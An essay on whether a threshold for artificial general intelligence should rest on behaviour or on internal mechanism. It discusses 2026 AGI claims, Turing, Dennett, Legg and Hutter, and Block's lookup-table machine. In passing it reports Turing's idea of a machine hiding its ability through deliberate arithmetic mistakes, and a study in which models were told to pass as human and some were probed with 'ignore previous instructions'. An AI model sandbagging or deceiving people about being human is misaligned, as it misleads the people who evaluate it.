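# Behaviour or internal mechanism: what could set a threshold for general intelligence

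## What a threshold for general intelligence would be

General intelligence is, roughly, the flexible ability to handle many kinds of cognitive problem, including new ones. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers, philosophers and companies disagree about how to tell whether such a machine exists, and part of the disagreement is about what a threshold for general intelligence should refer to.

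Some people favour a behavioural threshold, a level of performance that is enough to call a system generally intelligent. Applying it requires only behavioural evidence, which is what an observer can learn from a system's outputs for given inputs without looking inside it. Opponents reply that processes nobody would call intelligent can produce the same outputs. They want the threshold to refer to mechanism, the internal process that turns a system's inputs into outputs, described in terms of computations and representations.

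### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he left it to the reader to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

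The AGI Society, a research association with its own journal and conference, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or an evidentiary threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Many tests have been proposed, and the Society compared Astra's results against a long list of them. Even a very good result on one test does little to establish that a system is AGI. Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles under one of two test set-ups, but ARC Prize cautions against reading such a score as proof of AGI.

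Both men had definitions available to them. The Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Brockman seems to have agreed with Altman more than with the charter. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Huang had used a modest working definition earlier in the year, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia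 at zero.

The charter's standard and Huang's app are both behavioural thresholds, but a system could meet Huang's without coming near the charter's. So "AGI has arrived" can be true by one and false by the other, even if everyone agrees about what Astra can do. Brockman's dating of AGI is similarly loose. He told reporters that people looking back would place its creation at "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Somebody applying a stated test could say which model had passed it, but Brockman was offering a personal belief and did not claim to have run such a test.

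### Three questions that a claim of AGI runs together

An announcement that AGI has arrived sounds like an answer to three questions: what makes a system generally intelligent, what would show that it is, and where to draw a line for a practical purpose, such as deciding when a safety rule applies.

Chemists keep the corresponding questions about acids separate. A high concentration of hydrogen ions makes a solution acidic, and litmus paper turning red shows that it is acidic. A regulator decides how acidic a factory's waste water may be, considering the effects on fish and pipes as well as the ion concentration. Philosophers call the ions constitutive of acidity and the litmus result evidential. Likewise, a fact is constitutive of intelligence if it is part of what makes a system intelligent, and evidential if it only helps us find out whether the system is intelligent.

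Proposed thresholds for AGI differ in which of these jobs they do, and their wording often obscures the difference. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, so showing that a system does this settles whether it is an AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and, as the AGI Society recounts, proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because success is only evidence, a system might pass this test and still lack generality.

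The distinction also means that a person can define intelligence by behaviour or mechanism and test for it by the other. Someone who believes that only the right internal process makes a system intelligent may still accept a behavioural test, because they think wide-ranging success is excellent evidence of that process. Someone who believes that intelligence is only the capacity to behave well across many situations may still want to look inside a system, since testers see a small sample of those situations and knowledge of the mechanism would help to predict the rest. Researchers can therefore study the internals of models without believing that intelligence consists in those internals.

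Even with a definition of general intelligence and a good test for it, anyone drawing a practical line must still decide how much is enough. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, treats generality and level of ability as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. For that reason Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI to those early models. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". If Goertzel is right, a line drawn there reflects people's interest in comparing machines with themselves rather than a natural boundary, though that interest may be a perfectly good reason for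 drawing it.

### What could make a system intelligent

Answers to the constitutive question vary more than the contrast between behaviour and mechanism suggests. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) sorted the field's definitions into five kinds. He wanted working definitions, which prescribe how a researcher will use a word, rather than dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use it. In his view, a good working definition is simple, stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary and leads to fruitful research, though it usually has to trade some of these against the others.

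Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by three sequences: the percepts it receives ($P$), its internal states ($S$) and its actions ($A$). Each kind of definition then specifies in what respect a computer $C$ must resemble a human $H$.

| Definition by | Required resemblance | Objection that Wang discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs: $P_C \approx P_H$, $S_C \approx S_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | Rules out any intelligence unlike a human brain |
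| Behaviour | Streams of inputs and outputs: $P_C \approx P_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | An intelligent extraterrestrial would fail |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems: at some moments $i$ and $j$, $p_i^C \approx p_j^H$ and $a_i^C \approx a_j^H$ | Nobody can say which problems require intelligence |
| Function | Particular cognitive functions, such as learning or planning: $f_C \approx f_H$, where $a = f(p)$ | The functions, studied separately, do not fit back together |
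| Principle | One rule leading from a whole history of experience to a whole course of action: $F_C \approx F_H$, where $A = F(P)$ | Intelligence may be too untidy for a single rule |

The best-known behavioural proposal is the imitation game, which Alan Turing described in 1950. In the original version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before. In today's usual version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

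Turing wanted a question that could replace "Can machines think?" Wang argues that he did not intend the game as a definition of thinking, though many readers have taken it for one. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that the machine would lose the game. He replied that if a machine can play well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". On this reading, success in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. "Sufficient" could mean either that playing well is itself a way of thinking, or that it is such good evidence of thinking that nobody need ask for more.

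OpenAI's charter and Huang's billion-dollar app fall under capability. So does the "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang's other objection to capability definitions, besides the missing list of problems, is that people do not usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility in turn, even where that method works perfectly. The demand for a mechanism rests on the same intuition, though Wang raises it in an argument about how to define a field of engineering rather than in a philosophical thought experiment.

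Wang himself defines intelligence by a principle, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply in the same journal, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition, partly because people use the word that way when they talk about animals and human experts.

The five kinds matter for thresholds because Wang denies that they lead to the same result. Progress by one standard need not be progress by another, and he would treat them as separate research fields that share a name for historical reasons. On the capability view, intelligence is a set of problems that a system can solve, and machines can keep extending the set past anything people manage. If intelligence is instead a principle, a system can follow it partly or fully, and Wang sees no room for a superior sort of intelligence beyond following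 it fully. A threshold would then mark the arrival of a certain kind of process rather than a level of capability.

### Levels of description, and two ways to multiply

In Wang's notation the internal states $S$ appear in only one row of the table, the one that calls for something like a brain. Read strictly, the definitions by function and principle compare only which outputs go with which inputs. Most people who ask about mechanism want something in between, and David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, supplied the usual vocabulary for it. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

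- The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why, and so which output belongs to each input.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other.
- The implementation level covers the physical stuff that carries out the steps, whether neurons or silicon.

Behavioural evidence bears most directly on the computational level. In this dispute, "mechanism" refers mainly to the algorithmic level, so a person can insist on the right mechanism without requiring neurons.

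Multiplication gives a small example. One machine stores a table of the 100 products from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9 and looks up the answer. A second machine uses the school algorithm. It finds each one-digit product by repeated addition and multiplies longer numbers digit by digit, carrying, shifting and adding. For one-digit numbers, the two machines do the same thing at the computational level but quite different things at the algorithmic level. No test of their answers to one-digit problems can distinguish them, even if it includes all 100.

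The machines give different results for 47 × 36. The second machine works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, adds them and returns 1,692. The first machine has no entry for the problem and returns nothing. Its builder can fix this with a larger table, but covering all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, whereas the second machine needs no change. Once the larger table is in place, two-digit tests no longer distinguish the machines either, and the tester has to move on to three digits.

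A pupil who knows the times tables by heart also retrieves 7 × 6 instead of working it out, so if anything disqualifies the first machine, it is not retrieval alone. But the pupil uses the table as part of a procedure that works for numbers of any length, while the first machine has only the table.

### Two readings of "no quantity of behaviour is enough"

People who reject behavioural thresholds often say that no amount of behaviour could ever be enough. They may mean that behaviour never entails intelligence, because an unintelligent process could conceivably have produced any record of good answers, however long. Or they may mean that behaviour never even makes intelligence probable, which is a much stronger claim.

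The multiplying machines support the logical reading. A table could hold the answers to any finite set of problems, so a perfect score does not guarantee that the machine calculates. The philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation history, extends the point to conversation.

Nothing about probability follows from this directly. A thousand heads in a row do not entail that a coin is biased either, and nobody would bet on its being fair. How far evidence should move somebody depends on a ratio, which Bayes' rule makes explicit. Write $I$ for "the system is intelligent" and $B$ for the observed behaviour:

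$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

The odds that a system is intelligent after a test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of the behaviour if the system is intelligent to its probability if the system is not. The logical reading requires only that the second probability, $P(B \mid \text{not } I)$, be above zero. The stronger reading requires it to be high enough on every test to keep the ratio from becoming large.

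Suppose a tester draws 20 problems at random from the 10,000 two-digit multiplication problems and a machine gets them all right. A table holding half of the products would manage that about once in a million attempts, so the tester can nearly rule out a half-filled table. A complete table would manage it every time, so the tester's conclusion should depend on how likely a complete table was to begin with. A modern computer can easily store 10,000 entries, which makes the score poor evidence that the machine calculates. The same score on six-digit problems would be stronger evidence, because a complete table for those needs a trillion entries.

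So the stronger reading depends on facts about the world: which unintelligent processes could produce the behaviour, how large they would have to be and how likely it is that anybody has built one. A system that imitates human writing is a more worrying candidate than a lookup table. R&D World reports that Marcus has called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from people's habit of crediting programs with human abilities. If he is right, a system trained on human writing would sound intelligent whether or not it was, and its fluent conversation would be very weak evidence of intelligence. To establish the stronger reading, a critic would also have to show that no harder or less familiar test could provide better evidence.

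## The case that behaviour can be enough

People who accept behavioural thresholds think that a test can be hard enough to settle whether a machine is generally intelligent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a conversation in which an interrogator tries to catch the machine out. He asked whether a machine could play so well that the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as with a human player. This replaced the question "Can machines think?", which would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If these came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which Turing considered absurd.

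The players only type, so their looks and voices do not count, and the interrogator can bring up nearly any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds the chess move and, after about 30 seconds, gives 105,621 for the sum, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine playing to win would hide its ability by making arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since accuracy would give it away.

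Turing did not claim that the new question meant the same as the old one. He thought the old one "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted that he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the substitution was fair. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, as saying that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". He wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could do more than calculate.

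### Turing's answer to Jefferson

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means nobody can be sure that a machine thinks without being the machine. By the same reasoning, he argued, nobody can be sure that another person thinks, yet people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing endlessly about one another's minds.

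Turing doubted that Jefferson wanted to go to that extreme, and offered him the oral examination as a more reasonable standard. Examiners use it to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. Turing imagined a machine defending a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day", and the machine objects that it would not scan. The examiner then tries "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer such questions, and Turing expected Jefferson to stop calling a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

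Turing's reply combines an argument about fairness with an argument about evidence. The first is that people credit one another with thought because of what they say and do, so anyone who refuses a machine the same credit for the same conduct should give a reason. The second is that persistent questioning, as in an oral examination, exposes people who have only memorised the answers. A critic can reject the first argument and still agree that good answers to unexpected follow-up questions are strong evidence of understanding. Turing acknowledged that consciousness remained mysterious, but he thought one could answer his question without solving that mystery.

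### What a short conversation can probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the evidential argument in his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?". He regarded the imitation game as a quick probe. A few minutes of conversation sample only a few abilities, but he thought nothing could do well in an unrestricted conversation without having many other abilities that the interrogator did not test.

His analogy was a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all four almost certainly offers much else. Somebody could build a dreary town with only those four attractions, but hardly anyone would do so except to fool the test.

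Language works well as a test because understanding ordinary sentences takes knowledge that they do not state. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers rely on what they know about parades and committees to tell who is meant. An interrogator can invent endless examples like this on any subject.

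This is a claim about evidence, so it can fail in practice even if it is right in principle. It assumes that the conversation is unrestricted, which is why Dennett was unimpressed by contests that limited the topics. It also assumes that the interrogator uses that freedom and that nobody has built a system just to pass the test, as in the example of the dreary town.

### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

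For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player game with 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each participant played eight rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

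Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They instructed the models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. In some games they also told the models to adopt the persona of a laconic, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was a check on the interrogators, who would have picked it as the human half the time if they had been guessing at random.

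| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than chance. They identified the real human in only 27% of those games, far below the 70% in Turing's prediction. The ELIZA result makes it unlikely that they were merely inattentive, although some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

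The result is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks, mainly because of what the interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators identified machines more reliably when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. They resist the suggestion that the persona was just a trick, since the machine had to seem more human than an actual person each time. Still, five minutes of chat with a layperson is much less searching than the conversation Dennett had in mind, and a longer game with expert interrogators would test his argument better.

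### A measure without a human opponent

Defenders of behavioural tests do not have to defend imitation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who have both since worked at Google DeepMind, complained years earlier that the Turing test rewards faked typing errors and feigned incompetence at sums. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recall a contest in which a judge took a real person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare. From the features that ten definitions by psychologists had in common, they arrived at intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

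$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Rewards stand in for goals, so an environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else with a notion of success.
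- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

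One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is the best policy, and it is right half the time. If both coins always land heads, this policy never wins, but an agent that keeps track of the results soon switches to guessing two. The fair and biased versions count as separate environments, so an agent that can cope with both gets a higher total score. The formula therefore captures adaptability without referring to how the agent adapts.

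The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence and want agents to profit from it on average, but they do not want to reward luck. In another of their examples, a player receives a banknote each time he says "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when the questioner shoots him. A player who failed to spot the pattern might survive by saying "no", but he would do badly in the many simpler games where the pattern holds.

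The definition does not restrict the agent's internal workings. Legg and Hutter treat planning, reasoning and learning as capacities that produce intelligence, and allow that quite different capacities might produce it too. On their account, intelligence consists of behaviour across every computable environment, not just the ones somebody has tested. They acknowledge that the objection about lookup-table machines applies to any test of external behaviour, including theirs. In practice, testers could only approximate the score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

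### Why the ranking depends on a choice

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem, because it can greatly change the weight an environment gets. Legg and Hutter thought the choice hardly mattered, since changing the machine alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. But weight falls exponentially with complexity, so an environment whose description is 20 bits longer on one machine than on another gets about a millionth of the weight there.

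Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as always turning left, one can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. With a suitable reference machine, this environment dominates the sum. An agent that always turns left then scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

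Excluding contrived reference machines would require an agreed way to say which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers admitting only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, a chosen machine using short programs, but rejects this as a solution because somebody still has to choose that machine. Looking for an agent that is better everywhere does not remove the need for weights either. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some.

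Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those below that level almost completely determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

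This means that "a wide range of environments" has no neutral interpretation, so whoever sets a behavioural threshold has to decide which environments matter and how much, but it isn't a reason to look inside the agent.

### Levels of capability

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that decision openly in "Levels of AGI" (2023). They wanted tests to use tasks that people value in the real world for economic, social or artistic reasons. Their scheme separates performance (how well a system does) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). A system can be emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and either narrow or general. The levels refer to human performance, with "competent" starting at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes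 the result as a structured space instead of a single threshold.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues require cognitive abilities for generality, as well as metacognitive ones such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required. How a system accomplishes its tasks does not affect its level.

Their reason for leaving process out is more modest than Legg and Hutter's. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they define AGI by capabilities because researchers have little insight into the mechanisms of many AI systems. They accept that interpretability, the study of a trained model's internal workings, might one day yield usable definitions that mention process. Because the choice reflects what people can currently measure, someone could use the levels today while believing that intelligence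 consists in the right mechanism.

The scheme is also less precise than its table of levels suggests. Morris and colleagues set requirements for future benchmarks but did not supply a set of tests, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that how percentiles convert into levels needs to be specified further. *Defining AI Agents* reports the criticism of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scheme with a framework for testing systems across a range of cognitive abilities, and keeps human capabilities as the reference point.

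### The argument that general intelligence is already here

The most prominent recent use of behavioural evidence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment that Nature invited from the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist David Danks. They conclude that current large language models (LLMs) already have human-level intelligence.

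They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that people have general intelligence, so they reject requirements that people would fail. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California lists four things they consider unnecessary: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking and superhuman ability. No individual knows everything, so a machine that makes mistakes or has gaps in its knowledge may still qualify.

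Chen and colleagues do not offer an exact threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any such line is "inevitably arbitrary", but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. Chen and colleagues therefore need to show only that LLMs resemble humans more than calculators in the relevant respects.

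They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that leading LLMs already meet the first two, and they do not require the third because few people ever make a revolutionary discovery. They consider it a double standard to ask more of a machine, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without examining how anyone's brain works.

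No single result proves the conclusion. The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Imitation is a plausible rival explanation when the only evidence is conversation. It becomes less plausible when a system solves hard problems in unrelated fields, provided that the system had not already seen the answers. The tiers are useful to the extent that they rule out rival explanations, so a thousand more conversations like those Jones and Bergen recorded would add little to the argument.

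One rival explanation is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Critics who hold this view expect LLMs to fail on truly new problems, so success on such problems counts against it. Olympiad performance is relevant because the organisers set new questions every year. Turing answered a similar complaint, that machines never do anything really new, by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His reply suggests that a machine need not create something out of nothing, but it leaves open how different a problem must be from the training data to count as new.

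Other critics deny that LLMs have world models, meaning internal representations of how the physical world works. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By that definition, a system shows that it has a world model if it correctly predicts what would happen if somebody put an ice cube in a hot pan, or took the pan off the heat first. Researchers can therefore test for a world model by asking questions. But this definition is about behaviour, and many critics were making a claim about mechanism, so they can accept the test results and still object. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued for the importance of mechanism in a reply to Chen and colleagues.

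Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies is open to a similar complaint. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that they define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve movement, it seems odd to accuse a critic of anthropocentric bias for mentioning movement. Will Conner added that the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could resemble people enough to count as generally intelligent and still fall short of a demanding definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

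### Whether people and machines present the same evidence

According to the parity argument, people judge each other by behaviour. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, denies that behaviour is all they rely on. When somebody reports a pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, grew up learning what pain is, shares the listener's evolutionary history and has a body that can be injured. These facts support the inference from the speaker's words to an inner state. They are missing for a machine, so the inference has to rest on behaviour alone.

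The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point in the discussion on Daily Nous. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an item in a grocery store grew on a plant. If they learnt that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks LLMs call for the same caution because large teams built them, whereas other people's brains are known to work in roughly the same way as one's own. He would trust intelligent behaviour more readily in an alien with a silicon body, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

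I find no good way to save the simple version of the parity argument from this.

The same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a system trained on human writing than when it comes from a person. Defenders of behavioural tests can concede this, because it shows that an observer should demand more behavioural evidence from the system, not that no amount would be enough.

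Bayes' rule makes the concession precise. Suppose that, before any test, an observer puts the odds of general intelligence at 1,000 to 1 for an adult stranger and 1 to 1,000 for a certain machine. Each then does something that is 1,000 times as probable from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. The stranger's odds rise to a million to 1, while the machine's only become even. A second, independent success that is equally strong evidence raises the machine's odds to 1,000 to 1, where the stranger's began. But the second success adds little if the same training data would let an unintelligent system succeed at both tasks. Testers therefore need tasks for which the training could not have prepared a shortcut. Maudlin's shoppers could similarly test a suspicious fruit by planting one of its seeds and seeing what grows, as well as by cutting it open.

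Konigsberg's choice of pain may also exaggerate the gap between people and machines when it comes to intelligence. A person can behave exactly as if in pain and feel nothing, but someone who keeps solving unfamiliar problems without help has the ability to solve them, whatever their nervous system is like. Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as nothing more than that ability across enough environments, so biology matters only as a clue to how a system would behave in untested situations. Konigsberg wants to know whether the ability comes from reasoning or from memorised answers, and anyone who thinks intelligence depends on that difference will find that the definition omits what matters most.

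Another reader asked Maudlin whether a system that worked quite unlike a human could ever perform well enough to persuade him. He answered that output alone never could, and gave the lookup table as his reason.

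## The case that no amount of behaviour is enough

Philosophers have long discussed lookup tables like Maudlin's, and Ned Block gives the fullest argument from them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems could respond identically to everything that happened to them, and to everything that might have happened, although one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. They would differ in how they process information between input and output. Block calls the view that intelligence depends on this processing psychologism, and opposes it to behaviourism, which defines mental states by how a creature behaves or would behave. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another.

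Other people had thought of the table before Block. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with mentioning it casually in 1956. In the same year McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a definition of thinking has to refer to how a machine arrives at its responses. Block was the first to work the idea out thoroughly, and he used it to argue against the best behaviourist definition he could construct.

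### From passing a test to a capacity

The crudest reading of Turing's proposal defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. The test then can't be wrong, so a machine that fails can't be intelligent but unlucky. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, meaning a standing tendency that a single test might not reveal, solves that problem but still relies on the judge. An expert might mark down an intelligent machine after recognising its machine-like style, while a naive judge might be fooled by almost any program. The chatbot ELIZA worked mainly by looking for key words. If somebody typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would find "father" and ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Even so, the secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it silly to let the nature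 of thought depend on how easily people are fooled.

He therefore removes the judge. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" replies in purely behavioural terms, though he doubts it and calls the supposition an enormous concession to behaviourism. He also requires the system to reply sensibly to whatever the questioner might have said, so that it cannot qualify through a lucky run of easy questions. Finally, he replaces the disposition with a capacity. The resulting definition, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

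The change to a capacity protects the definition from three arguments that philosophers generally regard as fatal to behaviourism about pain, belief and desire:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that mental states produce behaviour only in combination. Somebody who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognise it and don't suspect a practical joke involving axle grease, so nobody can define the desire by the reaching.
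- Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. One can equally imagine people who feel none and fake it perfectly.
- A paralysed person can be in pain without being able to do anything about it.

Someone who is paralysed or plays dumb still has the capacity to reply sensibly, so these cases don't count against the new definition. Faking intelligence doesn't seem to count against it either. It is easy to pretend to be in pain, but hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly, in answer to any question, without being intelligent. Block needed an example of such a pretender, so he proposed the lookup-table machine.

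### The machine

Suppose that the test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed on a keyboard with a limited number of keys, so only finitely many conversations could take place in that time. Block's programmers and their machine then proceed as follows:

1. The programmers list every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker makes sense throughout, even if the first speaker types gibberish.
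3. They record these conversations on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
5. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The programmers need judgement and imagination to decide what makes sense. The machine only has to match strings.

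Block also describes a smaller version, structured as a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, one to everything the judge might say next, and so on. If the judge had only three options on every turn, the programmers would need 3 replies for the first turn, 9 for the second and 27 for the third, or 39 for a three-turn conversation. With ordinary English, the tree would be far too large to exist, but it would still be finite.

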